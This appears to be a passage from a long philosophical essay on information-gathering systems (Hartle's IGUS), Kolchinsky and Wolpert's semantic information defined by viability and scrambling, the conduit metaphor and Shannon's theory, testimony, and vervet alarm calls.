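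In a footnote, Hartle withdraws his earlier claim that we evolved to use the regularities of quasiclassical realms, saying that there is no historical evidence for such selection. The claim suggested that we might have begun outside these realms and then adopted one, but we are physical systems that already belong to one. The frog example still holds, because frogs' ancestors could compete at catching flies within the quasiclassical world.

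### Hartle's three conditions and his robot

In 2021 Hartle defined an IGUS as an approximately localised subsystem of the universe that meets three conditions, which leaves some freedom about exactly where it ends:

1. It acquires information about its environment.
2. It uses the regularities in that information to create and update a model of its environment, the schema.
3. It acts on the schema's predictions, typically acquiring new information as it does so.

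He illustrates this with a robot that watches a stack of lettered cards whose top card changes from time to time. The robot has four memory registers, P0 to P3. At regular intervals it erases the image in P3, moves the other images along one register, and stores a new image in P0. P0 therefore contains the robot's present, and the other three contain its memory of the past.

Two computational processes use these images. The first, U, uses the images in all four registers to build or update the schema, which might include a rule about the order of the cards. The second, C, combines the schema with the latest image in P0 to predict what will come next, make decisions and direct the robot's behaviour. Hartle labels U "unconscious" and C "conscious", but the design doesn't depend on these labels. He thinks the concept of an IGUS has been useful because it keeps many features of a human observer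 but omits those, like consciousness, that are hard to describe physically.

The robot also connects the two lines of work. Each time it clears P3, it loses an image, which by Landauer's argument requires a minimum amount of energy. If the top card rarely changes, the four images are nearly the same, and the robot could in principle compress them before erasing anything. The regularity that makes a schema possible would therefore also reduce the energy needed to run the memory.

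Hartle is inconsistent about whether an IGUS needs a schema. His second condition requires one, and he lists cockroaches, bacteria, aircraft on autopilot and thermostats as IGUSes. Later in the same paper he writes that "not every IGUS develops a schema", because many computers gather data without constructing one. He also says that an ant colony is certainly an IGUS but declines to say whether it has a schema.

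Even if almost anything can count as a schema, including a thermostat's fixed setting, a simple thermostat still fails the second condition because it never updates that setting in light of what it has registered. One could drop this condition and define an IGUS as anything that acquires information and acts on it. That would admit the thermostat, though it might still not be an agent, and the definition would lose the connection with learning and prediction that made the 1994 version informative. Inherited responses are an intermediate case. The frog's hard-wired version of Newton's laws is plausibly a schema, but natural selection has updated it over many generations, and the individual frog may never change it. Dretske would say that such a frog isn't acting on information for its own reasons. Gell-Mann and Hartle's definition covers evolving lineages as well as thinking individuals, so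 it doesn't require the updating to happen within one animal's life.

It isn't clear who invented the term. Hartle says that he and Gell-Mann coined it in their work on the quantum theory of closed systems, but Zurek's article also uses "information gathering and using system" and the same abbreviation. The journal received Zurek's article in June 1988 and a revised version in March 1989. Gell-Mann and Hartle presented their paper in May 1989, at a workshop whose proceedings Zurek edited. We can't tell from these dates who first used the phrase in conversation.

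### Recent attempts to generalise the IGUS

Physicists and philosophers have continued trying to specify the minimum an observer needs. *Towards a Generalized Theory of Observers* (Elshatlawy, Rickles and colleagues, 2025) builds on Hartle's IGUS and on Everett's description of observers as automatic machines that store the results of their measurements. The paper's minimal observer has sets of internal states, inputs and actions. One function gives its next state from its present state and input, and another gives its action from its state. It must also have a boundary, and its actions must change its surroundings in ways that affect its later inputs.

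Elshatlawy and colleagues show that a thermostat qualifies as a minimal observer. Its state becomes ON when the air is cold and OFF when it is hot, and this switches the heater on or off. An electron doesn't qualify, because it has no internal mechanism that updates in response to what it senses. But the thermostat's next state doesn't depend on its previous one, so it retains nothing from earlier readings. Elshatlawy and colleagues accept that a minimal observer needs no memory or learning, although they also describe record-keeping as common to different kinds of observer.

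The definition may also be too broad. Wind changes the shape of a sand dune, and the dune's shape changes how the wind reaches it afterwards. The same two functions could describe this process. Excluding the dune would require explaining why the wind's effect on it isn't sensing, but the formal definition relies on the idea of sensing without defining it.

*The Informational Observer in Relational Quantum Mechanics* (2026) requires a full observer to keep records. In relational quantum mechanics, facts hold relative to physical systems, and any system can briefly fill this role by interacting with another. The paper calls a system in this role a P-observer, and even a qubit, the simplest quantum system, can be one. A full observer, or I-observer, has to retain and organise records over time so that it can compare the results of different interactions. A qubit could do this only with additional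 parts to store the information. By this standard, the memoryless thermostat would presumably not be a full observer, while Hartle's robot might be.

*Quantum Processes under Epistemic Constraints* (2026) requires much more. It defines an ideal observer as a movable automaton with inputs, outputs, a memory, a clock, and units that process information and language. The signals exchanged must have a meaning in some language, which makes these observers closer to Wheeler's observer-participants than to Zurek's demon. Simpler systems might still approximate this ideal. A bacterium can move, keep a brief record and act on it, which is enough for Hartle to call it an IGUS, but it has no language for reporting what it finds.

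## Information that a system needs to keep itself going

It is unclear whether a thermostat meets Hartle's definition of an IGUS, because the definition requires an internal model. Dretske's account excludes newborn animals because it requires a history of learning. Kolchinsky and Wolpert proposed a test that requires neither. In this test, one scrambles the correlations between a system and its surroundings, leaves everything else unchanged, and sees whether the system now persists less well. If it does, some of those correlations were helping to keep it going. They call the correlations that help the system persist "semantic information", and correlation in general "syntactic information".

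The test depends only on what happens next, so it applies to a robot or a protocell as well as to an evolved animal. Dretske's accidental duplicate would pass it at once.

### Viability

The test needs a number for how well a system persists, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert call its viability. They define it as

V = −H(X_τ),

where X_τ is the system's state at some chosen later time τ and H is Shannon's entropy. The entropy describes a spread of probabilities, so one has to imagine many copies of the system that all start under the same odds. If nearly all the copies end up in a few states, viability is high, meaning close to zero. If they end up scattered over many states, it is low.

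This works as a measure of survival because there are far more ways to be dead than alive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite an estimate that the possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* outnumber the arrangements that make a living cell by a factor of about 2^46,000,000. A system that could be almost anywhere among its possible states is therefore almost certainly not in one of the living ones. If n states are viable and N are not, the probability of being in a viable state is at most

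1 − (H − log₂ n − 1) / (log₂ N − log₂ n),

so as entropy rises, the best possible chance of being alive falls. They also chose entropy because physicists know how it relates to heat and work.

### The scrambling test

Let p(x, y) be the probability that the system starts in state x while its environment is in state y. Full scrambling replaces this with p(x) × p(y). The system's states are as common as before, and so are the environment's, but knowing one no longer helps anyone guess the other. The same physical laws then run forward from both starting points, and the value of the information is the difference in viability at the end:

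ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled).

With rocks in fields, one can picture the scrambling as moving each rock to a random field. A year later the rocks are about as likely to have crumbled as if they had stayed put, so whatever a geologist could learn from a rock's bleached face has almost no value to the rock. Hurricanes last only while heat flows from a warm sea to cooler air, but if they are moved among warm seas, an hour later they are doing about as well as before. A hurricane needs a warm sea, but its state doesn't need to match the details of the particular sea it is over. Some birds hide food and remember where. A bird moved to a random forest can't find its stores and is more likely to die within the year, so what it remembers has a high value.

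### A worked example

An invented example shows how the quantities fit together. A forager stores two bits, one recording whether food lies to the left or the right, and the other whether a nearby flower is red or white. All four combinations are equally likely, and the memory is always correct. The forager goes to the side it remembers, eats if the food is there, and otherwise starves before time τ. A living forager has 2 bits of entropy, because it is in one of 4 equally likely states, one for each combination of memories, while a dead one has 10 bits, because it is in one of 1,024 other equally likely states.

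With its memory intact the forager always survives, so the entropy at τ is 2 bits. If we scramble the bit about food, it goes to the wrong side half the time, and the entropy becomes

1 + (½ × 2) + (½ × 10) = 7 bits.

The first term is the uncertainty about whether the forager is alive, and the others are its entropies when alive and when dead, each weighted by the probability of that condition. The information is worth −2 − (−7) = 5 bits of viability. Here the bound given earlier equals the forager's chance of survival, one half.

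Full scrambling shows that the information matters but not which part of it matters. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore also consider partial scrambling, which makes the system blind to some distinctions in its environment and not to others:

| What the memory still matches | Mutual information | Chance of survival | Viability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and flower | 2 bits | 1 | −2 |
| Food only | 1 bit | 1 | −2 |
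| Flower only | 1 bit | ½ | −7 |
| Neither | 0 bits | ½ | −7 |

The optimal intervention removes as much mutual information as possible without changing viability. Here, that is the intervention in the second row, which leaves one bit. The amount of semantic information is therefore one bit. Dividing it by the 2 bits the forager started with gives a semantic efficiency of one half.

The value of semantic information can change while the amount stays the same. If there were a million ways of being dead instead of 1,024, the forager would still have one bit of semantic information, but the bit would be worth more. The value can also be negative. Suppose a mutant always goes to the side opposite the food it remembers. It always starves, so its entropy is 10 bits, and scrambling its memory would save it half the time. Its information is worth −3 bits, though the amount is still one bit.

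Kolchinsky and Wolpert's own model has an agent in the middle of a row of five places. Food is equally likely to be in any of them, and the agent knows exactly where it is, which takes log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. The agent moves towards the food and eats it on coming within one place of it. Only about 1.37 of those bits are semantic, an efficiency of about 0.6. Food in any of the three middle places is already within reach, so the agent needs to know only whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. This information raises the agent's viability by 22.1 bits, mostly because they gave the dead state 100 bits of entropy. A version of the agent that moves away from the food also has 1.37 bits of semantic information, but it lowers the agent's viability by 13.7 bits.

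They also compare the information's value with the work needed to acquire it. Landauer's argument and its later extensions imply that acquiring a bit generally takes at least kT ln 2 of work, which could instead have lowered the system's entropy by one bit. Dividing the value by the mutual information gives what they call the thermodynamic multiplier, which is about 9.5 for the food-seeking agent. They don't assume that the system itself does this minimum work, or that it does only the minimum.

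A result from 2026 supports the separation of amount from value. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, studied a controller that senses an unpredictable yes-or-no challenge, stores it and has to produce a matching response. They proved that if it fails with probability ε, below one half, then each link in the chain must carry at least

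1 − [ε log₂(1/ε) + (1 − ε) log₂(1/(1 − ε))] bits,

provided the challenge can't affect the response by any other route. So this kind of control does require information. But they also built two controllers whose links carry exactly the same amounts, 0.53, 0.71 and 0.53 bits. One succeeds 78.8% of the time. The other reverses every action and succeeds 21.2% of the time. No measure of how much information flows through them could tell the good controller from the bad one.

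Kolchinsky and Wolpert think that their measure, unlike mutual information, isn't symmetric. I think the asymmetry is only in the sign of the value. In the invented example, we can treat the food as the system and the forager as its environment. The forager always finds the food and eats it, but after scrambling, half of the food survives. As long as eaten food ends up in more varied states than uneaten food, the correlation affects how well the food persists. The food then has one bit of semantic information about the forager, with a negative value. One could say that only systems with a positive value use information, but that would also exclude the mutant that runs away from food, which arguably uses its information badly.

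### Stored and observed information

The forager and the bird start with their information already in memory, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert call stored semantic information. A bacterium swimming towards sugar relies mostly on what its receptors pick up along the way. Scrambling its starting state would not reveal how much it depends on this information, because the cell would soon register the sugar concentrations around it and steer by them.

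For cases like this they measure a flow, the transfer entropy:

I(Y_t ; X_{t+1} | X_t).

The transfer entropy from the environment to the system is how much the environment's present state Y_t reduces uncertainty about the system's next state X_{t+1} once the system's present state X_t is known, summed over all steps up to τ. The intervention keeps the starting probabilities but changes how the system responds, so that at each step its next state depends on only some features of the environment, or on none. Observed semantic information is the transfer entropy the system needs to keep its viability unchanged.

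Suppose an agent starts with no information about which of two places has food, and registers the right one at the first step. It has no stored semantic information at the start, because there is nothing yet to scramble. If we scramble the flow of information from the environment to the agent, it registers each place half the time regardless of where the food is, and finds food half as often. Kolchinsky and Wolpert offer this dependence on incoming information as a definition of observation, as distinct from correlation. Unlike Wheeler's definition, theirs doesn't require a community to agree on what the results mean.

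### A forager with a faulty sensor

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied the test to a simulated forager. It crosses a square field containing about 1,000 food items, moving in a straight line at constant speed and burning fuel as it goes. When an item comes within 4 units, a sensor gives its direction. The forager turns that way and doesn't change course until it has eaten something. It collects anything that comes within 1 unit. Each item supplies a tenth of a tank of fuel, new items keep appearing as old ones decay, and the forager dies when the tank is empty. Viability here is the forager's expected lifetime rather than negative entropy.

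The researchers scrambled the information by making the sensor inaccurate. With noise η, the error in the direction is equally likely to be anything up to 180° × η on either side, so each detection supplies log₂(1/η) bits. A sensor that can be wrong by up to 45° gives 2 bits, and one that can be wrong by up to 180° gives none. The researchers ran 10,000 foragers at each of 200 noise levels.

Making a nearly perfect sensor somewhat worse had almost no effect on how long the foragers lived, but past a certain point lifetimes dropped steeply. The location of that point follows from the geometry. A forager that sets off towards an item 4 units away with an error of θ passes it at a distance of 4 sin θ. It collects the item if that distance is at most 1, which allows errors of up to about 14.5°, or roughly 3.6 bits per detection. Sowinski and colleagues call this point the semantic threshold.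 An extra bit lengthened life most near the threshold. Well below it, an extra bit did little because the forager still missed most of its targets.

The threshold depends on the ratio of the two distances, not on the forager's speed or how fast it burns fuel. It stayed in the same place at six different speeds, and when the foragers wandered at random between detections instead of going straight. The value of the information did vary. Foragers with useless sensors still run into some food by accident, and by Sowinski and colleagues' formula they last about 0.83 of the time that a full tank would. They start with half a tank, so the figure would be 0.5 if they found nothing. At a high enough speed, they would find so much food by accident that they would hardly ever die, and the sensor would make no difference.

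This is the most convincing application of the theory so far, but it departs slightly from the theory as Kolchinsky (one of the paper's authors) and Wolpert first stated it. Their version requires an optimal intervention to leave viability exactly the same. Even a small error makes the forager travel slightly further to each item, and the extra distance shrinks about fourfold with each added bit but never reaches zero. Taken literally, the original theory would therefore count every bit as semantic, however precise the sensor. The threshold makes sense only if we decide how small a loss to ignore. The simulations also added noise in only one way, so they don't show that 3.6 bits is the least a forager could manage with.

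Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Life*, say that researchers have found similar thresholds in networks of coupled oscillators and in a model of a planet covered in daisies. The daisy model is weaker evidence. Sowinski, Ghoshal and Frank (2024), in *Exo-Daisy World*, defined viability as the share of the habitable land that the daisies cover, and measured how strongly the daisies were correlated with the planet's temperature and its star's brightness. But they left out the scrambling, because trying every intervention would have taken too much computing. Their results can therefore show when the daisies and their planet become more closely correlated, but not which of those correlations the daisies need.

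### Rovelli's version

The physicist Carlo Rovelli published a closely related definition two years before the 2018 paper, crediting the idea to a model that its two authors had presented at a conference. Rovelli (2016), in *Meaning = Information + Evolution*, supposes that an organism is alive while its entropy stays below some threshold. Let P be the probability that it has crossed the threshold by a later time, and P̃ the same probability after someone erases the correlation between one of its internal variables and something outside. The correlation is "directly meaningful" if the two differ, and its significance is

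M = P̃ − P.

For the invented forager, the bit about food has a significance of ½ − 0 = ½, and the bit about the flower has none.

Rovelli adds a second category for correlations that are indirectly meaningful. A bacterium surrounded by plenty of food gains nothing from knowing where the food is, but he still counts the correlation as meaningful because it could help the bacterium survive somewhere else. He says the same of correlations that make it easier to acquire useful ones later, which is how he hopes to extend his account from bacteria to people reading newspapers. This category includes correlations that a test in a single environment would miss, but it is difficult to limit. The colour of the flower could matter too, if red flowers one day grew only near food, and it is hard to think of a correlation that couldn't matter in some setting.

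Rovelli's version deals better with single mistakes than Kolchinsky and Wolpert's. They say that a system misrepresents the world when its information has negative value, but this describes a system that habitually does the wrong thing. A forager that is right nine times in ten has valuable information and is still mistaken the tenth time. For Rovelli, if a state that makes a bacterium swim left occurs when the food is on the right, the information in that state is not true on that occasion.

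Evolution doesn't appear in the formula, despite the title, so someone could calculate M for a robot or for a cell assembled by accident. *Does purely physical information have meaning?* (2020), a comment on the paper, takes the Darwinian element to supply the meaning in Rovelli's definition. I think natural selection instead explains why the world contains so many organisms whose correlations help them survive, while comparing P̃ with P identifies those correlations.

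### Information that shortens a life

Living things don't always act in ways that keep them alive. In some species of spider, the female often eats the male when they mate. A male who follows her scent to her web may die that evening, while one whose sense of smell we had scrambled might live for weeks. By the scrambling test, the information in the scent has negative value for the male, like the mutant forager's information about food, even though he seems to use it well.

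Philosophers have argued over the same difficulty in accounts that define a trait's function by what it contributes to the organism's self-maintenance. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011) credit Craig Delancey with raising it in 2006, and the standard example is semen. Artiga and Martínez, in *The Organizational Account of Function is an Etiological Account of Function*, add the calls greylag geese use to stop their young from trying to fly too early, which save goslings without benefiting the parent.

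Saborido and colleagues answer that parent and offspring together form a larger system, which maintains itself for longer than any one animal lives. Artiga and Martínez object that this turns the account into one based on ancestry, the kind it was supposed to replace. In *Functions, organization and etiology*, Mossio and Saborido reply that Artiga and Martínez misunderstand "closure", their term for the way the parts of such a system depend on one another and together maintain the conditions they all need.

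A defender of the scrambling test can give the same answer and treat the spider's lineage as the system. If we scramble the males' sense of smell, fewer of them mate, and the lineage does worse. The objection about ancestry has less force here, because the test still depends only on what happens after the scrambling. But on this answer the information is valuable to the lineage, even though it was the male who smelled the scent and walked towards it. The answer also relies on our being free to choose where the system ends.

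The value of information can also be measured by growth instead of survival. Bartlett and colleagues describe research on this measure, which biologists call the fitness value of information. For example, a plant might produce two kinds of seed, one that grows only in wet years and one that grows only in dry years, with wet and dry years equally common. If the plant can't predict the weather, it does best to produce half of each, and it loses half its seeds every year. With a reliable cue, which supplies one bit of information, it could produce only the right kind, and its population would double one extra time per generation. On this measure the spider's information is valuable, because it leads to offspring.

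The same paper describes a proposed experiment with simple molecules that copy themselves in a flow reactor, under light that switches between weak green and strong orange. Each colour favours a different kind of molecule. If the mixture changes neither too fast nor too slowly, it should preserve a trace of the last colour, and the theory predicts that output will rise in proportion to the mutual information between one period of light and the next. The experiment would test the link between information and growth in a system much simpler than a cell. But a measure based on growth doesn't apply to a robot that doesn't reproduce.

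### How long to wait, and what counts as surviving

The score depends on when we measure viability. The bird that has hidden its food would score close to zero after an hour, because birds don't starve that fast, and also after a century, when it would be dead either way. In the model with five places, Kolchinsky and Wolpert measured viability at the fifth step, when an agent that finds no food dies. A step earlier, none would have starved. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025), which adapts the theory to drug delivery, likewise says that the result depends strictly on the moment chosen.

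I don't think this is a serious problem for the value of information. A coat is more useful in winter, but its usefulness is still real. It is more of a problem for the claim that a system has a certain number of meaningful bits, because the number depends on the period of time considered. For human beings, Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest periods from about 100 milliseconds, the fastest reaction time, to about 100 years. They also suggest looking for the period at which the measure is largest, but a person depends on some information for the next second and other information for the next decade, so a single period would miss one or the other.

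Low entropy is only a rough proxy for being alive. The bound given earlier implies that a system with high entropy can't have a good chance of survival, but not that a system with low entropy has one. If the invented forager always ended up in the same state when it starved, its entropy would be 0 bits when dead and 2 bits when alive, so starving would be the better outcome by this measure. Kolchinsky and Wolpert admit that a system can have low entropy and still be unlikely to be viable. They also point out that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a system that turned from one into the other would count as having persisted.

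The drug-delivery paper instead uses the probability that the system is in a viable state. For the invented forager, this changes the value from 5 bits to a difference of one half in the chance of survival, and leaves the amount of semantic information at one bit. It also deals with the frozen forager. But it requires specifying which states are viable, and nobody can list them for a real bacterium. Sowinski and colleagues used expected lifetime, which requires only a definition of death, and this is easy to give when death means an empty fuel tank.

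These choices bear on whether the theory does without an outside interpreter. Sowinski and colleagues call viability "endogenously defined", and Bartlett and colleagues say that nobody imposes it from outside. The 2018 paper, more cautiously, says that the scientist chooses the viability function. It defends this choice on the grounds that one function can apply to anything from a rock to a galaxy, and that a system nearly always has to exist to achieve any other goal. The male spider is an exception to the second point, but the first seems right, and it makes the choice less arbitrary than picking a separate goal for each system. Once someone has chosen what counts as persisting, the physics determines which correlations matter, and nobody has to interpret them.

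## Whether communication moves information from sender to receiver

Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure a flow of information from the environment into a system, and Dretske used the word "flow" in the title of his 1981 book. The word suggests something that moves from one place to another, as sound waves and sugar molecules do. If information also moves this way, its user only has to receive it, but otherwise the user has to do more.

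### Packages and blueprints

English speakers mostly talk about communication as if it carried ideas from one person to another. They talk about putting ideas into words, getting meaning out of a sentence and finding a paragraph empty. In *The conduit metaphor*, the linguist Reddy (1993, first published in 1979) listed about 140 expressions of this kind and only thirty or forty alternatives. On the conduit model, a speaker puts a thought into words and the listener takes the same thought out. The listener has little to do, so the most likely cause of a misunderstanding is that the speaker put the thought into words badly.

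Reddy's alternative is a story about toolmakers. Each lives alone in a walled sector of a large wheel, and a machine at the hub can pass sheets of paper between sectors but nothing else. Alex, who lives among trees, builds a wooden rake and sends Bob a drawing of it. Bob's sector is full of rocks, so he makes the head out of stone. His rake is so heavy that he decides it must be for digging up rocks, and he redesigns it with two large prongs. When Alex receives the drawing of this pickaxe, he can't see much use for it and realises that Bob has misunderstood. They can work out what the other has built only after many exchanges. If the conduit model were right, the machine at the hub would duplicate objects, and an exact copy of the rake would appear in Bob's sector at the push of a button.

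In this story misunderstanding is normal, and agreement takes work from both sender and receiver. McCarty (2006), in *problematic metaphors*, quotes a long passage in which Reddy concludes that libraries contain no ideas, only "odd little patterns of marks". A skilled reader can use the marks as instructions for assembling thoughts that resemble the writer's. This can fail because the writer may have seen a different world and used the language slightly differently.

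The evidence from English is weaker than Reddy thought. Grady, in *The “Conduit Metaphor” Revisited*, points out that people don't extend the delivery metaphor very far. They rarely talk about sealing ideas in a poem, and couriers and parcels have no standard counterparts in talk about language. People also use the same container words where nobody has sent anything, as when they say that a detective couldn't get much information out of a partial shoeprint, or that tree rings contain the story of a region. Grady proposes that these expressions come from several more general metaphors, including one that treats information as the contents of whatever we learn it from. If so, English speakers aren't committed to much of a theory about sending. But Reddy's toolmakers could still be a better model of communication than the conduit, regardless of how people talk.

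### What Shannon's scheme sends

Many writers equate the conduit model with Shannon's theory. Day (2000), in *The "Conduit Metaphor" and The Nature and Politics of Information Studies*, refers to "a transmission or conduit model" and finds it in Shannon's diagram of a source, transmitter, receiver and destination. Coyne (2020), in *Place is the code*, presents Reddy as a critic of Shannon and of Warren Weaver, who explained the theory to a wider public. Reddy criticized only the misleading language in which the theory's founders had described it. He thought that the theory itself, properly understood, counts against the conduit model.

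In April 1775, colonists in Boston arranged to hang one lantern in a church steeple if British troops were leaving by land and two if they were crossing the river. Watchers on the far bank knew the code, so when they saw two lights, they could select "by water" from the two alternatives they already had. If the two routes had seemed equally likely to them, the lights gave them one bit of information. A stranger who saw the same lights without knowing the code would have learned nothing about the troops.

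In a passage that Coyne quotes, Reddy describes Shannon's scheme as one in which the sender selects from a set of alternatives and sends signals that the receiver uses to repeat the selection. Reddy says that the alternatives "are not mobile, and cannot be sent", and that the signals "cannot contain anything".

The word "message" can mean the marks on a page, as in "I got your message but haven't read it," or the thought they express, as in "All right, I get the message." This ambiguity is harmless on the conduit model, where the thought is inside the marks. In Shannon's theory, only the signal travels, but his diagram obscures this by using the word "message" at both ends. Reddy preferred Shannon's own statement that the receiver reconstructs the message from the signal.

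The transmission model also leaves out what the message is about. Day quotes Weaver's comparison of the theory to "a very proper and discreet girl accepting your telegram", who ignores its meaning but must be ready for any message a customer brings. Day objects that Weaver nevertheless applied the theory to language in general, and even to ballet, and judged communication by whether the receiver behaved as the sender intended. This is a fair objection to Weaver's broader claims, but it doesn't undermine the engineering theory.

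That theory gives a precise sense in which people can send information. Suppose a channel reverses one binary digit in ten at random. By the same calculation as for the warm-or-cold sensor, it can convey at most about 0.53 bits per digit. Shannon proved that below this limit, a long enough code can make errors as rare as one likes. Someone who sends 100,000 digits can therefore choose any one of 2^50,000 messages, and with a good code the receiver will almost always identify the right one. Díaz Nafría and Pérez-Montoro (2011), in *Is Information a Sufficient Basis for Cognition?*, point out that the chance of error still isn't zero, so even Shannon's best codes don't meet Dretske's demand for a probability of 1. These codes still make it reasonable to speak of transmission, even though only a pattern of energy travels.

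### One signal and several receivers

The same signal can carry different information for people who know different things, as with the message about where John was. So a signal does not contain its information the way a box contains a hat, since everyone who opens the box finds the same hat. A version of Dretske's chess example shows how much the information can differ.

Suppose an opponent's knight has just moved from h4, from which it could move only to f3, f5, g2 or g6. Someone in the next room announces that it isn't on f3. Ann knows only where the knight started, and thinks the four squares equally likely. Ben remembers that the opponent has other pieces on g2 and g6. Carol saw the knight land on f5 before she left the board.

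| Listener | Squares possible before | Squares possible after | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | f3, f5, g2, g6 | f5, g2, g6 | 0.42 bits |
| Ben | f3, f5 | f5 | 1 bit |
| Carol | f5 | f5 | 0 bits |

Prior knowledge can increase the information a person gets from a signal as well as reduce it. Ben gets more than twice as many bits as Ann because of what he already knew. Carol, like the employer who watched the draw, learns less from the signal because she already knew more.

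A defender of the conduit could reply that all three listeners received the same content, that the knight isn't on f3, and that Ben worked out the rest. This reply has some merit, and Dretske separates what a sentence means from the information it carries. If Herman says he won't come to a party, his words mean only that, but they may also carry the information that he dislikes the host or that he can speak English. But even the plain meaning reaches only people who know the language and how chess players name the squares. The reply also doesn't help with a shoeprint or a tree ring, which has no plain meaning.

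The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela went further and took the receiver's contribution to show that communication transmits no information. In *The Tree of Knowledge* (1987), they rejected what they called the metaphor of the tube, in which communication starts at one end of a tube and comes out at the other. They argued that an outside event can only trigger a change in a living thing, whose own structure determines what the change will be. On their view, animals communicate when they trigger changes in one another that coordinate their behaviour.

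Maturana and Varela's premise resembles Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes, and it seems right, but their conclusion doesn't follow. What the watchers across the river knew determined how they would respond to one lantern and to two. The number of lanterns still determined which response they gave, and Shannon's measure requires only this dependence. Maturana and Varela's argument is a good one against the conduit model, but it doesn't work against the transmission model.

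### Flow without a sender

Dretske calls information an "objective commodity" that instruments can receive and pass on, which resembles the conduit metaphor, but many of his examples have no sender. Tracks in the snow carry information about the animals in a wood, and light from a star carries information about the star's chemical composition, though neither is an attempt to communicate.

One thing can carry information about another even when nothing passes between them. In his 1981 book, Dretske considers two receivers that get the same broadcast, such as televisions tuned to one station. Someone watching the first can learn what is on the second, though no signal goes from one set to the other. Dretske calls this a ghost channel.

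Dretske's talk of flow is best taken as shorthand for chains of dependence of the kind the xerox principle describes. Díaz Nafría and Pérez-Montoro go further and argue that, in his system as a whole, information is less a commodity than a process in which someone learns to tell one condition from another. That seems true of his account of belief, but it is less convincing for the starlight, which depended on the star's composition long before anyone learned to read a spectrum.

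Wheeler is even less inclined to think that content travels from sender to receiver. He thinks that when a detector clicks, talk of a photon's existence on its way from the lamp is "only a blown-up version of the raw fact, a count". In his view, meaning comes later, as the joint product of the evidence available to those who communicate. Reddy's toolmakers similarly reach a shared understanding through repeated exchanges.

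But people can produce a meaning together without learning anything about the world. Wheeler mentions the physicist Fritz Houtermans, who was in prison in Kharkov during Stalin's terror. Everyone in a cell would help compose a confession that was adequate but implicated as few other people as possible. These confessions had a clear meaning, but they carried no information about the crimes they described, because the prisoners had made the crimes up.

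Wheeler could answer that the prisoners weren't working from all the available evidence. But that answer requires something to count as evidence before people agree on what it means, which would bring his view closer to Dretske's. Wheeler says we have yet to learn how to tell a closed network of communicators from an open one, or reality from a very absorbing game of poker. Dretske's requirement that what people say depend on what happened looks like the obvious place to start drawing these distinctions.

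### Whether testimony transfers knowledge

People learn most of what they know by being told it. On the usual view, the speaker's knowledge passes to the hearer. If the speaker knows something and sincerely says it, and the hearer is justified in accepting it, the hearer then knows it too. The hearer can't come to know it in this way unless the speaker knows it. Graham (2000), in *Transferring Knowledge*, thinks this view owes much of its appeal to a comparison with handing over goods, and gives two cases in which the speaker has knowledge but the hearer doesn't gain it.

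In the first case, soldiers planning a coup bribe or threaten a country's reporters to write that the president has been assassinated, whatever happens. Only one reporter, Andy, refuses. The assassination succeeds, Andy sees it, and his newspaper prints his report. A woman who happens to pick up that paper believes him, but she would have believed any of the other reporters just as readily. Graham says that Andy knows the president is dead but that she doesn't.

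Andy's report carries the information that the president died, since he would have written something else if the president had lived. The reader's state of mind after reading it doesn't carry that information, because a false report would have put her in an equivalent state. Graham compares her to a light bulb that either of two other bulbs can turn on, so when it lights up, it shows only that one or the other is on.

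The second case adapts an example of Dretske's. George can always tell a Médoc from a Chianti by taste. He knows that Médoc is in Bordeaux, but he also thinks, wrongly, that Tuscany is in Bordeaux. At a dinner where the hosts are serving both wines, he drinks a Médoc, and the next day he tells his friend Michael that he had a Bordeaux. According to Graham, George knows that he drank a Bordeaux but Michael doesn't, because George would have said the same about a Chianti.

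C. A. J. Coady objected that George's evidence is no better than Michael's if we describe it as a taste that George associates with Bordeaux. Graham answers that the two wines taste different to George, who confuses them only because he is mistaken about geography. Some readers may still doubt that someone so confused knows he drank a Bordeaux. Graham compares George to a New Yorker who thinks New Mexico is in Mexico but still knows that Wisconsin is in the United States.

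Graham proposes instead that a hearer can learn something from testimony only if the hearer's own state of understanding carries the information. This moves the test from the speaker to the hearer, as the toolmakers would suggest. It also brings back the problem of which possibilities count. If the plotters had bribed only newspapers that this reader never opens, she would presumably know about the assassination, but it is hard to say how many of those papers would have to reach her local shop before she no longer knew. Graham limits his argument to reports of things people have perceived, and leaves open whether testimony about mathematics or general facts works differently.

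There also seem to be opposite cases, in which hearers gain knowledge that the speaker lacks. In an example Jennifer Lackey described in 1999, a teacher who doesn't believe in evolution teaches it accurately because the school requires it, and her pupils come to know things that she doesn't even believe. If this is right, knowledge can't simply pass from her to them. Her lessons still depend on the facts, through the textbook and the biologists behind it.

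### Alarm calls

Biologists have argued over a similar question about animals. In 1978 Richard Dawkins and John Krebs proposed that signals evolve because they change other animals' behaviour to the signaller's advantage, and compared them to advertising. Their 1984 paper gave receivers a larger role, as "mind-readers" who learn to predict what a signaller will do. Michael Owren, Drew Rendall and Michael Ryan argued in 2010 that biologists should define signals by their influence on receivers and stop explaining them by the information they carry. Lean summarises this criticism in *Ideal Observations* by saying that the idea of an intangible content draws attention away from the physical design of signals. For instance, a sudden, loud shriek startles most mammals whatever caused it. Robert Seyfarth and colleagues replied the same year that nobody can explain how listeners respond without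 considering what they learn from a call.

The best-known evidence comes from vervet monkeys, which give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. In experiments published in 1980, Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler played recordings to wild vervets in Kenya from a hidden loudspeaker. After a leopard call, monkeys on the ground tended to run into the trees. After an eagle call they tended to look up or run for cover, and after a snake call they looked down. Because no predator was in view, the calls themselves must have caused the different responses.

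This doesn't settle the dispute, because each of the three sounds might just trigger its own response, as a button would. In 1988 Cheney and Seyfarth reported a more revealing test with the "wrr" and the "chutter", two calls that sound quite different but that vervets give in the same situation, on meeting another group. The researchers repeatedly played one monkey's wrr when no other group was near, until the listeners paid it little attention. The listeners then also took little notice of a chutter from the same monkey, but they still responded to a chutter from a different one. When the researchers tried this with leopard and eagle calls, listeners who had stopped responding to one kind still responded to the other.

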